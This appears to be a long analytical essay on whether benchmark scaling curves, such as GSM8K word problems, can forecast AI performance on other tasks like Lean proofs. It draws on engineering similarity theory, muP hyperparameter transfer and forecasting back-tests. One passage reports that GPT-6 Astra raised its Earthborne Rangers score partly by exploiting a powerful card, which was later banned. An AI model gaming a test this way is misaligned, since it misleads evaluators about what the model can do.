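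However, this component accounts for only 6.6 percent of the variance, and parallel analysis doesn't retain it. The apparent trade-offs are also largely a product of the method. Krakauer removed the general component from every score and found that the remainders had an average correlation of −0.24. Because the general component is close to an average of the five scores, each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero. Five quantities with equal variances that always sum to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The grouping of benchmarks could also partly reflect difficulty, because scores on easier tests such as GSM8K flatten earlier.

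A different check supports a more moderate version of the split. After Krakauer removed the trend with release date, all ten correlations among the five benchmarks were still positive, and the first component accounted for 77 percent of the variance. GSM8K correlated at 0.90 with HumanEval but only 0.47 with GPQA Diamond. Word problems may therefore be a better guide to some tasks than to others, but these results give no evidence that improving at them makes a model worse at hard reasoning.

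### What developers pay for

Developers' spending offers evidence beyond benchmark results. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Developers often build or buy an environment for the model to work in, such as a code repository or a copy of a website.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from AI labs and companies that build these environments. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a high-quality replica of a product like Slack at around $300,000. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. According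 to IEEE Spectrum, labs are collectively investing billions.

The tasks that developers buy fit the contingent view well. Demand is growing strongly for tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records in replicas of office software. Developers would have much less reason to pay for these if practice on mathematics improved everything else, because mathematics tasks are cheap to make. They need little more than a question and an answer that a program can check. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks don't transfer as well to other capabilities. This is one person's impression, and companies that sell specialised tasks benefit if their customers share it.

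The way vendors sell tasks could also strengthen correlations between benchmarks. An exclusive deal costs about four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one, so labs have a reason to buy tasks that their rivals also use. If several companies buy similar mixtures of tasks and increase their spending together, their models will improve in similar ways even if training on one task doesn't improve performance on another.

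People who favour the general-capability view can reasonably reply that reinforcement learning could generalise very well even if developers are buying all this specialised data, as Epoch AI itself accepts. Practice with customer records may teach a model how to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes, as well as where the buttons are. One researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should be similar to one another and use common skills, advice that would make little sense if every ability were separate.

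Developers might also pay for direct training when transfer is strong. Suppose practice on other tasks would raise a model's score on office work by eight points, and direct practice would raise it by ten. The extra two points could be worth the cost if businesses are choosing between rival products. Spending on direct training is therefore evidence that developers expect it to add something, but not that they expect transfer to be weak.

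Proponents of general capability can also point out that Epoch AI's second component is small and that Krakauer's doesn't pass the usual test. But the second component could also be small in a contingent world, as long as companies had similar priorities. In the budget example above, every correlation is equal, so no second factor stands out. Controlled training experiments can measure transfer more directly.

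### Tests on tasks that developers have not targeted

Epoch AI proposed another test, which is to check whether scores on an unusual benchmark correlate with general capability when none of its questions are in the training data. A strong correlation would favour the "deep" view, that ability carries over between kinds of task, and a correlation near zero would favour the "contingent" view, that each kind has to be improved separately. But outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract more attention, which could make models look less general than they are.

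Games became the main testing ground in 2026, and the early results favoured this view. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and colleagues wrote that a language model would almost certainly fail at a game it had not seen before, a claim central to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games that come without instructions, seemed to confirm it. People with no prior knowledge solved all 135 environments, but every leading model scored below 1 percent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. With hand-written supporting software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a game the software's developers knew and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one.

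The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that within months, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8 percent. Astra reached 99.9 percent with OpenAI's software, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests, so some of the earlier failures came from the test conditions. OpenAI had already found that two settings, one of which retained earlier reasoning, tripled Sol's score.

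The scoring rule also makes progress look more sudden. The score for a level is the number of actions a person needs divided by the number the model needs, with the result squared and capped at 1. A model that needs ten times as many actions as a person scores 1 percent, while one that needs 1.26 times as many scores 63 percent. A model could therefore improve for a long time with little change in its score before the score jumps.

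Results on ARC-AGI-3 also became harder to interpret once developers could prepare for the test. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format was public and could have created similar training puzzles, although there is no evidence that it trained the model on the exact tasks. A large gain on a famous benchmark could reflect better general reasoning, targeted practice or both.

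To reduce this risk, Epoch AI built *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) around an undisclosed variant of a well-known game. The benchmark consists of 100 positions, each with a single best move. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) reported that models had improved on these puzzles, even though developers seemed unlikely to have trained them on that game. Models also did nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which they build large software packages from scratch.

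These results count against the strictest form of the contingent view, on which performance on a task improves only if someone works on that task. They are consistent with a milder form, on which practice helps with similar tasks but not with distant ones. Skill at a well-known game may carry over to a variant of it, and knowledge of Python may help with a rarer language. Neither result shows that practice on word problems would help with something as different as a formal proof.

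A more obscure game gave a less favourable result at first. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested models on Earthborne Rangers, a long card-based game with 21 objectives. The models improved little over as many as 30 attempts and stayed far below the level of an expert player. The estimates were noisy, but GPT-5.2 may have played about as well as GPT-5.5, which suggests that general progress between the two models did little to improve their play. Epoch AI concluded that AI systems remained fairly limited by what their training covered.

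That conclusion needed revision by the autumn. GPT-6 Astra's score rose sharply, partly because the model exploited one powerful card, which Epoch AI then banned. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now describes leading models as performing above the median human on average and occasionally matching the best. The models also began to benefit from practice. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten attempts than with two.

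Developers may have achieved this without working on the game, which would favour the deep world, or they may have trained on similar games after the benchmark appeared. We would need to know what they trained on to tell which happened. Comparing many models would also help, because a rising score at the frontier doesn't show whether general capability predicts scores on this game as accurately as it predicts scores on popular benchmarks.

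Theorem proving can't serve as such a test, because some developers have deliberately trained models on Lean proofs. On the contingent view, someone forecasting proof scores should therefore rely less on GSM8K and more on how many proofs developers are adding to their training data. The MirrorCode result suggests that Lean's unfamiliar syntax may not be a serious obstacle by itself. But writing software in a rare language doesn't require a model to justify every step of a mathematical argument, so the result doesn't help with that harder part of the forecast.

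## The view from engineering that a curve holds only under similar conditions

Shipbuilders and chemical engineers regularly use tests on a small object to predict how a large one will behave. They can trust these predictions only if the two objects are similar in a precise sense that goes beyond shape. On the engineering view, a scaling curve for word problems is a series of small-scale tests. It holds for a larger model as long as the conditions behind it stay much the same, and it may fail once they change. Someone can take this view without deciding whether models have one general ability or many separate ones.

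### Similarity and dimensionless numbers

A dimensionless number is a ratio in which the units cancel, such as a slope of 1 in 10, which is the same in metres or feet. Two objects of the same shape are similar if every dimensionless number that affects the result is the same for both. An engineer can then convert measurements on one into predictions for the other.

Buckingham's theorem gives the number of ratios to match. If a physical relation involves n quantities measured in k independent basic units, one can rewrite it using only n − k dimensionless numbers. This works because physical laws can't depend on the choice of units, as *Similarity Learning with neural networks* (2024) explains.

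The drag on a ship, for example, depends on its speed v, its length L, gravity g, and the density and viscosity of the water. Together with the drag itself, that makes six quantities in three basic units (mass, length and time), which leaves three dimensionless numbers:

- The drag coefficient is the drag divided by density, speed squared and an area.
- The Froude number, v/√(gL), determines the pattern of waves.
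- The Reynolds number, vL/ν, determines how the water rubs against the hull. Here ν is the viscosity divided by the density.

For hulls of the same shape, the drag coefficient therefore depends only on the Froude and Reynolds numbers. An engineer can work this out without knowing the equations of fluid flow, but needs a complete list of the quantities that affect drag. The theorem doesn't give the formula that connects the three numbers, so engineers usually find it by experiment.

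### A ship in a towing tank

Suppose a shipyard tests a 1/25-scale model of a planned ship that will be 125 metres long and travel at 10 metres per second. To match the ship's Froude number, the yard has to tow the model at 1/√25, or 1/5, of the ship's speed, which is 2 metres per second.

| | Ship | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 125 m | 5 m |
| Speed | 10 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Froude number | 0.29 | 0.29 |
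| Reynolds number | 1.25 billion | 10 million |

The model now makes waves of the right shape, but its Reynolds number is only 1/125 of the ship's (1/5 of the speed times 1/25 of the length). Matching the Reynolds number in the same water would require towing the model at 250 metres per second, and the waves would then no longer match.

William Froude, a 19th-century English engineer, dealt with this by splitting the drag into friction and a remainder. The yard measures the model's total drag, subtracts the model's calculated friction, scales up the remainder, and adds the ship's calculated friction. In 1957 the International Towing Tank Conference adopted a widely used formula for the friction coefficient, 0.075/(log₁₀Re − 2)², where Re is the Reynolds number. It gives 0.0030 for the model and 0.0015 for the ship.

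If the model's total drag coefficient is 0.0045, then 0.0015 of it comes mainly from waves. Adding the ship's friction coefficient, also 0.0015, gives the ship a total of 0.0030. An engineer who applied the model's total directly to the ship would overestimate the drag by half.

### Why chemical engineers build pilot plants

A chemical reactor shows how a minor effect can become dominant at larger scale. Suppose a reaction gives off heat, and the vessel loses heat only through its wall. A vessel ten times as large in every dimension has 1,000 times the volume and produces heat in proportion, but its wall has only 100 times the area. Each square metre of wall therefore has to remove ten times as much heat.

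Heat passes through the wall roughly in proportion to the temperature difference across it. If a one-litre laboratory vessel runs 3 degrees hotter than its coolant, the 1,000-litre version would therefore have to run 30 degrees hotter than its own. But most reactions speed up as they get hotter and so release still more heat. If the rate doubles with every 10 degrees, the steady temperatures are as follows.

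| Volume | Steady temperature above the coolant |
|---|---|
| 1 litre | 3.0 °C |
| 2 litres | 4.1 °C |
| 5 litres | 6.6 °C |
| 10 litres | 12.4 °C |
| 11 litres or more | None |

Beyond about 10 litres, the reaction produces heat faster than the wall can remove it, and the temperature keeps climbing until the ingredients run out or the vessel fails. Engineers call this thermal runaway. A curve through the results at 1, 2 and 5 litres would be smooth and give little warning of it.

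This is one reason companies build pilot plants, which are small production systems between the laboratory and the full factory. A 30-litre pilot vessel would reveal the overheating while it was still fairly cheap to fix, for instance by adding cooling pipes inside the vessel.

The two cases show that extrapolation is reliable if the governing ratios match, or if engineers can calculate a correction for those that don't. It fails when an effect too small to notice in the tests dominates at full size and nobody has allowed for it.

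### What would have to stay similar for a language model

MIT News notes that the small models used to forecast a large model's loss come "from the same family". Models in a family typically share an architecture, a training recipe and a data mixture (the proportions of sources such as web text, code and mathematics). Keeping the data fixed also appears to keep the relationship between loss and benchmark scores consistent.

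A developer may not be able to keep the mixture fixed, though. Suppose, for example, that 1 percent of the training text is Lean code, developers use 20 tokens per parameter, and only 1 billion tokens of Lean code exist. A model with 5 billion parameters needs 100 billion tokens, and 1 percent of that is all the Lean code that exists. A model ten times larger needs ten times as much, so its developer has to repeat the Lean code ten times or make it a smaller share of the training text. The shortage doesn't affect the smaller models, but it could become the main limit on the larger one. Word problems are much easier to write than Lean proofs, so the curve for word problems might continue as before.

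The ratio of training tokens to parameters and the training recipe also matter. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, come closest to an engineer's matching of dimensionless numbers. They studied how loss falls during a training run. For each model, they divided the loss by its final value and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. Models from 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters then followed roughly the same curve, although the largest took about 1,000 times the compute of the smallest. This happened only when three things matched:

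- the number of training tokens per parameter
- the fraction of the run over which the optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters) averages its updates
- the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the updates changes during training

The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models, which differed in the first two of these conditions, did not line up. When curves do match, they can also help developers catch faults. In a run with 1.8 billion parameters, a departure from the shared curve revealed a numerical fault well before the loss itself began to rise. But these curves show only the shape of the loss over a run, so a developer still has to predict the final loss separately.

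Benchmark scores also depend on other conditions, especially the answer format, the number of attempts and the tools available. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored much higher on the ARC-AGI-3 games with OpenAI's software, although the model itself was unchanged. A curve that mixed results with and without such software would partly reflect the software's effect. Training recipes change too. Bergsma and colleagues write that most developers now finish training on material from benchmarks' own training sets, or add special mathematics, code or instruction data late in training. If a developer adds such a step between two generations of models, the older points on a benchmark curve may not predict the newer ones well.

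All of these conditions concern the same task at a larger scale, but going from word problems to proofs changes the task. Using a curve from word problems to predict performance on Lean proofs is like towing a model tanker to predict a submarine's drag, which doesn't work at any towing speed. Even if two language models share a data mixture, a training recipe and a ratio of tokens to parameters, the proof task still requires a different kind of answer, draws on a different part of the training data and often needs feedback from a proof checker.

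Some knowledge can still carry over. Naval architects use the same friction formula for many hulls, but they test each new design to measure its wave resistance. Word problems and proofs may also share some requirements, such as keeping track of several steps. If so, a word-problem curve could help forecast the shared part of proof performance, but researchers would have to measure the rest on proofs.

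### Settings that carry over between model sizes

AI researchers have also deliberately made small and large models behave alike by changing their hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. One of the most important is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters.

The best learning rate usually depends on a model's width, which is roughly how many numbers each layer passes to the next. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best rate for a small image classifier shifted by about a factor of ten as the width grew from 256 to 8,192. Using the narrow network's rate in the wide one gave very bad results, and sometimes training broke down completely.

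The solution resembles replacing a ship's speed with its Froude number. The sum of n independent random numbers with mean 0 and typical size 1 has a typical size of √n. If the best multiplier for a sum of 100 such numbers is 0.2, then the best for a sum of 10,000 is about 0.02. Both multipliers equal α/√n with α = 2, so one can find α on the small sum and use it for the large one. *Tensor Programs V* applies similar reasoning to each part of a neural network, in a method called maximal update parametrization, or μP. With the Adam optimiser, for example, doubling the network's width halves the learning rate of the middle layers, while the rate of the input layer stays the same.

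The researchers tuned the settings of a model with 40 million parameters and copied them to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7 percent as much compute as training the larger model. The larger model beat the published model of the same size overall and was comparable to one with twice as many parameters. Some of the gain may have come from the new model's different attention mechanism and higher numerical precision.

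The gains also varied by task. Compared with a rerun of the original settings, the new recipe lowered the loss from 2.03 to 1.98 and raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, from 66.7 to 72.0 percent. But on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy with several examples in the prompt fell from 77.1 to 74.7 percent.

This success in copying settings from small models to large ones doesn't help much in predicting performance on proofs from performance on word problems. *Tensor Programs V* warns in a footnote that the copied settings may not suit different data or tasks, and *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) describes using them on a new data set as an extended use of the method. The method also carries over settings, not performance. The best settings stabilise at a fairly small width, while the model keeps improving as it grows, so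 we can't tell from a large model's best learning rate how many theorems it will prove.

Later work supports the practice but casts doubt on the original explanation. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, note that many open models use variants of μP and that Grok-2's configuration files suggest it does too. But when they trained language models, the theory's core assumptions held only briefly at the start. For most of the run, weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters towards zero, kept models of different widths learning at similar rates. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested all 16 combinations of the four changes that distinguish μP from the standard set-up. Almost all the benefit came from a higher learning rate in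 the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers.

Researchers have extended the method, but they have needed a new rule for each dimension they added. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues tuned a model of 50 million parameters and used its settings, without further tuning, in a run with about 600 times the compute. They had to add rules for batch size (how much text the model processes before each update) and training length. For instance, the learning rate should double when the batch size quadruples. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) still calls reliable transfer an open problem for models that divide their work among more than about 128 specialised subnetworks.

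A formula without such a theory can do better. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.55 to 3 billion parameters and fitted a formula for the best learning rate. The formula lowers the rate by 40 percent when the number of parameters grows tenfold, and by 55 percent when the amount of training text does. They then trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. At both sizes, the formula gave clearly better results on two multiple-choice exams than settings transferred with an extended version of μP.

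They also found that tuning separate learning rates for different parts of the model brought no significant gain, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that tuning each part separately sped up training by a factor of 1.32 at large scale. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also tuned settings other than the learning rate and used a different kind of model, so both results could be right. Still, the disagreement shows that researchers have not settled which quantities need to match, even for training loss.

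### Where the analogy with engineering breaks down

Microsoft, whose researchers developed μP and then tested it with colleagues at OpenAI, drew the engineering comparison in a 2022 blog post. The company argued that space launches rely on centuries of research in aerodynamics and propulsion, and that theory could likewise spare AI developers much trial and error. This optimistic analogy fits the choice of a learning rate fairly well, but it doesn't extend easily to predicting what a model will be able to do.

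Aerospace engineers know the equations of fluid flow, and even without them they could list the quantities that affect drag. Nobody has a comparable list for mathematical ability. It might include the number of parameters, the amount and quality of mathematical text, the amount of reinforcement learning and the time allowed for reasoning, but nobody knows whether that would be complete. Even with a complete list, Buckingham's theorem would help little, because parameters and tokens are counts, with no units to cancel. The theorem therefore doesn't identify tokens per parameter as a ratio to match. Researchers had to learn that this ratio matters from experiments and their understanding of training.

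Theory has advanced further for loss. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts how quickly loss falls as the amount of training text grows, using only measurable statistics of the language. It also suggests that many architectures may have the same exponent on a given data set, while the exponent differs between data sets. If that is right, changing the data mixture could change the slope of a loss curve as well as its height. But the theory does not predict what a model with a given loss can do.

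In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) make this gap their main objection to claims about scale. They accept that researchers can test whether loss follows a power law. But they argue that the stronger claim, that new abilities appear as loss falls, can't be tested in the same way because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. This objection is somewhat too pessimistic about tasks that researchers already measure. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's pass rate on Python programs could have turned out wrong, and naive extrapolations on GSM8K and MATH did. The objection applies better to tasks that nobody has scored yet.

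Defenders of scaling curves can reply that engineers relied on empirical correlations before they had theory, and still do. People sailed ships across oceans for centuries using rules of thumb, and the 1957 friction formula draws heavily on towing experiments. Zhou and colleagues' formula is a recent example from AI. By this standard, a forecaster who finds that word-problem scores have closely tracked proof scores can use that relationship without explaining it.

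Engineers also record the range over which a correlation holds. In a smooth pipe, for example, flow is laminar at Reynolds numbers below about 2,000, and the friction factor is 16/Re. At higher values, the flow becomes turbulent, and the factor is roughly 0.079/Re^0.25. If an engineer extended the first formula to a Reynolds number of 100,000, the predicted friction would be about 28 times too low, even though the formula fits the low-speed measurements almost perfectly. Kalra and Barkeshli similarly warn that fitted formulas for learning rates may not hold outside the range of the data behind them.

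Forecasters should be equally cautious about a correlation between scores on word problems and scores on proofs. To establish one, a forecaster needs proof scores from several models, tested with the same tools and number of attempts. The forecaster should also check whether the next model's training data and methods fall within the range those models cover. If they don't, the closest equivalent of a pilot plant is a medium-sized model trained with the new data and methods and tested directly on proofs.

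## How well a scaling curve predicts its own task

A scaling curve's error on its own task limits how well it can predict another. To forecast a future model's proof score from a curve for word problems, a forecaster extends the curve to the new model, then converts the predicted word-problem score into a proof score. Suppose the extended curve is typically off by 6 points, the conversion is typically off by 8, and each point of error in the word-problem score shifts the proof forecast by one point. If the two errors are independent, the forecast is typically off by √(6² + 8²), or 10 points. Even a perfect conversion would leave a typical error of 6 points.

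This limit matters because a forecast is most useful before a developer has paid to train the new model. After training, the limit no longer applies, because anyone can test the model on word problems directly.

### Two forecasts from 2021

The GSM8K and MATH papers each estimate how large a model would have to be to do well on their benchmark. For GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues trained GPT-3 models of several sizes to imitate the worked solutions to the training problems. They assumed that the share of test problems solved would keep rising linearly with the logarithm of model size, in which case a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80 percent, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3. Their 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6 percent, so a line from that result to the forecast rises about 9.5 points for every tenfold increase in size.

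The line for MATH was much flatter. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40 percent accuracy. Their GPT-2 results give roughly the same figure. Accuracy rose from 5.4 percent at 0.1 billion parameters to 6.9 percent at 1.5 billion, or 1.3 points per tenfold increase in parameters, so the remaining 33 points would take another 26 tenfold increases.

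An estimate like this is extremely sensitive to small changes in the scores. The test set has 5,000 problems, and if one treats the two scores as independent samples, chance error alone could put the estimate anywhere from about 10^25 to nearly 10^80.

Cobbe and colleagues called their extrapolation naive and used it to argue for better methods. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that relying on scale alone would be impractical and that large gains would require new algorithms, but neither team predicted that AI would fail at these problems.

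Models soon outperformed both estimates. Jacob Steinhardt, who helped create MATH, notes in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that Huang and colleagues raised a language model's score on GSM8K from 74 to 82 percent in 2022. On MATH, Google's Minerva scored 50.3 percent in June 2022. The estimate of 10^35 parameters was about 2 × 10^23 times the size of PaLM, a very large Google model from that spring, which had 540 billion.

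*TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) reported 81.5 percent on GSM8K using two models with 1.3 billion parameters each, one to write solutions and the other to choose among them. Together they had 2.6 billion parameters, so the 2021 estimate was too high by a factor of about 3.8 million.

### Steps, data and verifiers

One change was that models learned to make good use of written reasoning. It already helped on GSM8K in 2021, when Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6 percent if it wrote out its steps and 5.2 percent if it gave only the answer. But Hendrycks and colleagues found that writing out a solution first made their models less accurate on MATH. Later models did benefit. The best MATH score reached 69.6 percent by June 2023, and Steinhardt guessed that about 8 points of that year's gain came from training a model on its own correct step-by-step solutions.

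Better training data had an even larger effect. Liu and colleagues compiled GSM8K scores for many models, including these:

| Model | Parameters | Extra training on word problems | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | None | 14.6% |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | None | 56.8% |
| MetaMath, built on Llama 2 | 7 billion | Rewritten benchmark training problems | 66.5% |
| MetaMath, built on Llama 2 | 70 billion | Rewritten benchmark training problems | 82.3% |
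| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | None | 44.6% |
| Phi-GSM | 1.3 billion | 12.3 million synthetic problems | 68.2% |

Making Llama 2 ten times larger added 42 points. The extra training added 52 points to the smaller version, and with that training, the same increase in size added only 16. The new data therefore raised the curve and made it flatter. Liu and colleagues' smallest model had 125 million parameters and scored 63.1 percent. Extending the 2021 line down to that size gives about 5 percent.

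To make the synthetic problems, Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write variations on GSM8K's training questions, each with a solution in the form of a short Python program. A computer ran the programs, so the small models didn't have to do the arithmetic. Generating the data cost only about $3,600, but it relied on a much more capable model. The result shows that a small model can learn to solve grade-school problems from a stronger one, but not whether anyone could have produced such a small model without first training a stronger one. Some other gains on GSM8K may reflect contamination, the presence of test questions in training data.

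The third change was the verifier, a second model that scores candidate solutions. Cobbe and colleagues generated 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one that their verifier ranked highest. They found that this helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger, which adds 14 points on their line. Liu and colleagues gained 13 points by using a verifier to choose from 48 solutions. Beyond about 400 candidates, Cobbe and colleagues' results got worse, probably because the search began to turn up wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

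The original line could still be roughly right for the methods of 2021, since nobody has used them to train a model with 10^16 parameters. It failed as a forecast because researchers changed the methods, which fits the engineering view.

### What human forecasters expected

Forecasters can allow for new methods, but they also underestimated progress on MATH. In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with prizes for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks. The central forecast for the best MATH score in June 2022 was 12.7 percent, up from 6.9 percent. The forecasters thought a score above 20 percent was extremely unlikely, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence.

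Steinhardt (2022) recounts in *AI forecasting one year in* that Google published Minerva's score of 50.3 percent on the day the question closed. If Google had published a day later, the best score at closing would still have been about 7 percent, and the forecast would have been slightly too high. A single new system can make the record score jump even when performance improves smoothly with scale.

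Another group of forecasters made predictions for 2024, in a tournament held in 2022. AI experts gave a probability of only 21.4 percent to the MATH result that models eventually reached, and forecasters with strong general track records gave it 9.3 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

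More recent forecasts have been better, at least one year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the best model reached 40.7. They were less accurate on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where they expected 62 percent and the best model reached 82. The forecasters were predicting the combined effect of scale, new methods and developers' priorities, so their success doesn't show that a scaling curve alone would have worked.

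### Whether past gains predict the next one

Vance (2022), in *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, examined published results and found that a task's improvement between a small model and a medium one barely predicted its improvement between the medium one and a large one. The two gains should be correlated if some tasks respond better to scale than others. On tasks from two large collections, BIG-bench and MMLU, the gain up to a model with 7 billion parameters had essentially no correlation with the gain from there to Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. For PaLM, gains between 8 and 62 billion parameters explained only 4 percent of the variance in gains between 62 and 540 billion.

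Several readers objected that the scores were too noisy, since many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions. Vance replied that noise should make the correlation negative. If the medium model scores high on a task by chance, the gain up to that model looks too large and the gain after it looks too small.

A simple model helps to assess this reply. Suppose each task has its own steady rate of improvement, and these rates differ between tasks with a standard deviation of τ. Each measured score also has an independent error with a standard deviation of σ. The correlation between the two gains is then

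(τ² − σ²) / (τ² + 2σ²)

With no real differences between tasks, the correlation is −0.5, so Vance is right that pure noise would not give zero. But the correlation is zero when τ equals σ. On a test of 100 questions with a score near 50 percent, σ is 5 points, so real, lasting differences of about 5 points between tasks could go undetected.

Vance thought it unlikely that the two effects would cancel out every time, but they don't have to cancel exactly. With about 60 tasks, a true correlation anywhere between −0.25 and 0.25 could easily produce a result near zero. Correlations in that range correspond to values of τ from about 0.6σ to 1.4σ.

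Other readers pointed out that percentages compress differences near 0 and 100. Vance repeated the Gopher analysis with log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretch both ends of the scale, and still found no correlation. But one reader saw a positive correlation in the PaLM data, especially with log odds or error rates.

Some readers also suggested that performance on each task follows an S-shaped curve, staying low, rising over a fairly narrow range of model sizes and then leveling off. If the models are far apart in size, most of the rise may fall between two of them, so a big gain between one pair of models doesn't help much in predicting the gain between the next pair. Testing models closer together in size would show where each task is on its curve.

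### Back-tests with more models

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) used 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, with compute varying by a factor of about 100,000. Epoch AI estimated each model's training loss from its size and amount of training data, then fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to benchmark scores. To test the method, it fitted the curve without the most capable models and compared the predicted scores for those models with their real scores.

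For scores averaged over many tasks, predictions over a tenfold increase in compute were off by 6 percentage points on average, and the error grew over larger increases. Single tasks were less predictable. Epoch AI predicted more than half of them to within 10 percent, but a minority had much larger errors, especially multiple-choice tasks. Even so, the fitted curves did significantly better than chance or a simple average for each task.

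This contradicts Vance's conclusion that progress on a task is unpredictable, but not the data. Two gains calculated from three models reveal little about the shape of a curve, while dozens of models can show a trend despite the noise. Averaging over tasks helps further, because errors on different tasks partly cancel. GSM8K and a Lean benchmark are each closer to a single task than to such an average, so 6 points may be too optimistic for either.

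### Predicting a large model from small ones

Epoch AI's back-tests mixed models from different developers. A developer can avoid much of the resulting variation by training its own small models with the same architecture and data as the planned large one. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, did this for two open models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained a "ladder" of 16 models with between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters, which together took less than 1 percent of the compute used for the two large models.

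They made each prediction in two steps. The first predicts task loss, which measures how little probability a model gives to the text of the correct answer:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five quantities are fitted separately for each task. The second step converts this loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

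Accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

In this formula, b and a + b are the lowest and highest possible scores, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and k sets the steepness. The results for the larger model were as follows:

| Task | What it tests | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | School and professional subjects | 51.3% | 51.6% |
| HellaSwag | Completing everyday descriptions | 85.3% | 83.2% |
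| PIQA | Physical common sense | 82.1% | 83.0% |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 59.9% | 61.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 77.6% | 74.1% |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 44.9% | 48.6% |
| ARC-Easy | School science, easier questions | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science, harder questions | 52.7% | 63.8% |

For both large models, predictions on the first four tasks were within about 2 points. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points. Both ARC predictions were far too low because the first step overestimated the loss and the second underestimated the accuracy at a given loss.

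These results are impressive because the 13-billion-parameter model used about 200 times as much compute as the largest model on the ladder. But the choice of tasks made the test easier. Bhagia and colleagues left out two tasks because scores on them didn't rise steadily among the small models. The eight they kept were all multiple choice, and none required a model to work through a mathematical problem.

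### How often the curves are regular

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined a broader set of 46 tasks from an earlier study. They plotted scores against each model's loss on general text. After a simple transformation of the loss, the points fell close to a straight line for only 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the rest, performance was noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, rose and fell, or jumped suddenly.

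Some of the other 28 tasks may still be predictable. Performance on a task with a sudden jump follows an S-shaped curve, which is hard to extend from its flat lower part. Some irregularity also comes from the choice of models. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend among models with similar losses, but another found a trend across a wider range of losses.

Small changes in set-up could change a scaling curve's shape, which should worry forecasters. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell with scale in one study but improved regularly in another, which used a different number of answer choices. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On CoQA, a question-answering test, one training data set looked better when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, and another did when they measured it on computer code.

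Researchers at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion in December 2025. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters. They skipped the intermediate step of predicting loss and fitted a power law directly to the logarithm of accuracy:

−ln Q = A / C^α

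Q is the share of questions answered correctly, C is training compute, and A and α are positive constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled Q so that random guessing scores 0. The formula has no minimum error rate because they assumed a model with unlimited compute could answer every question correctly.

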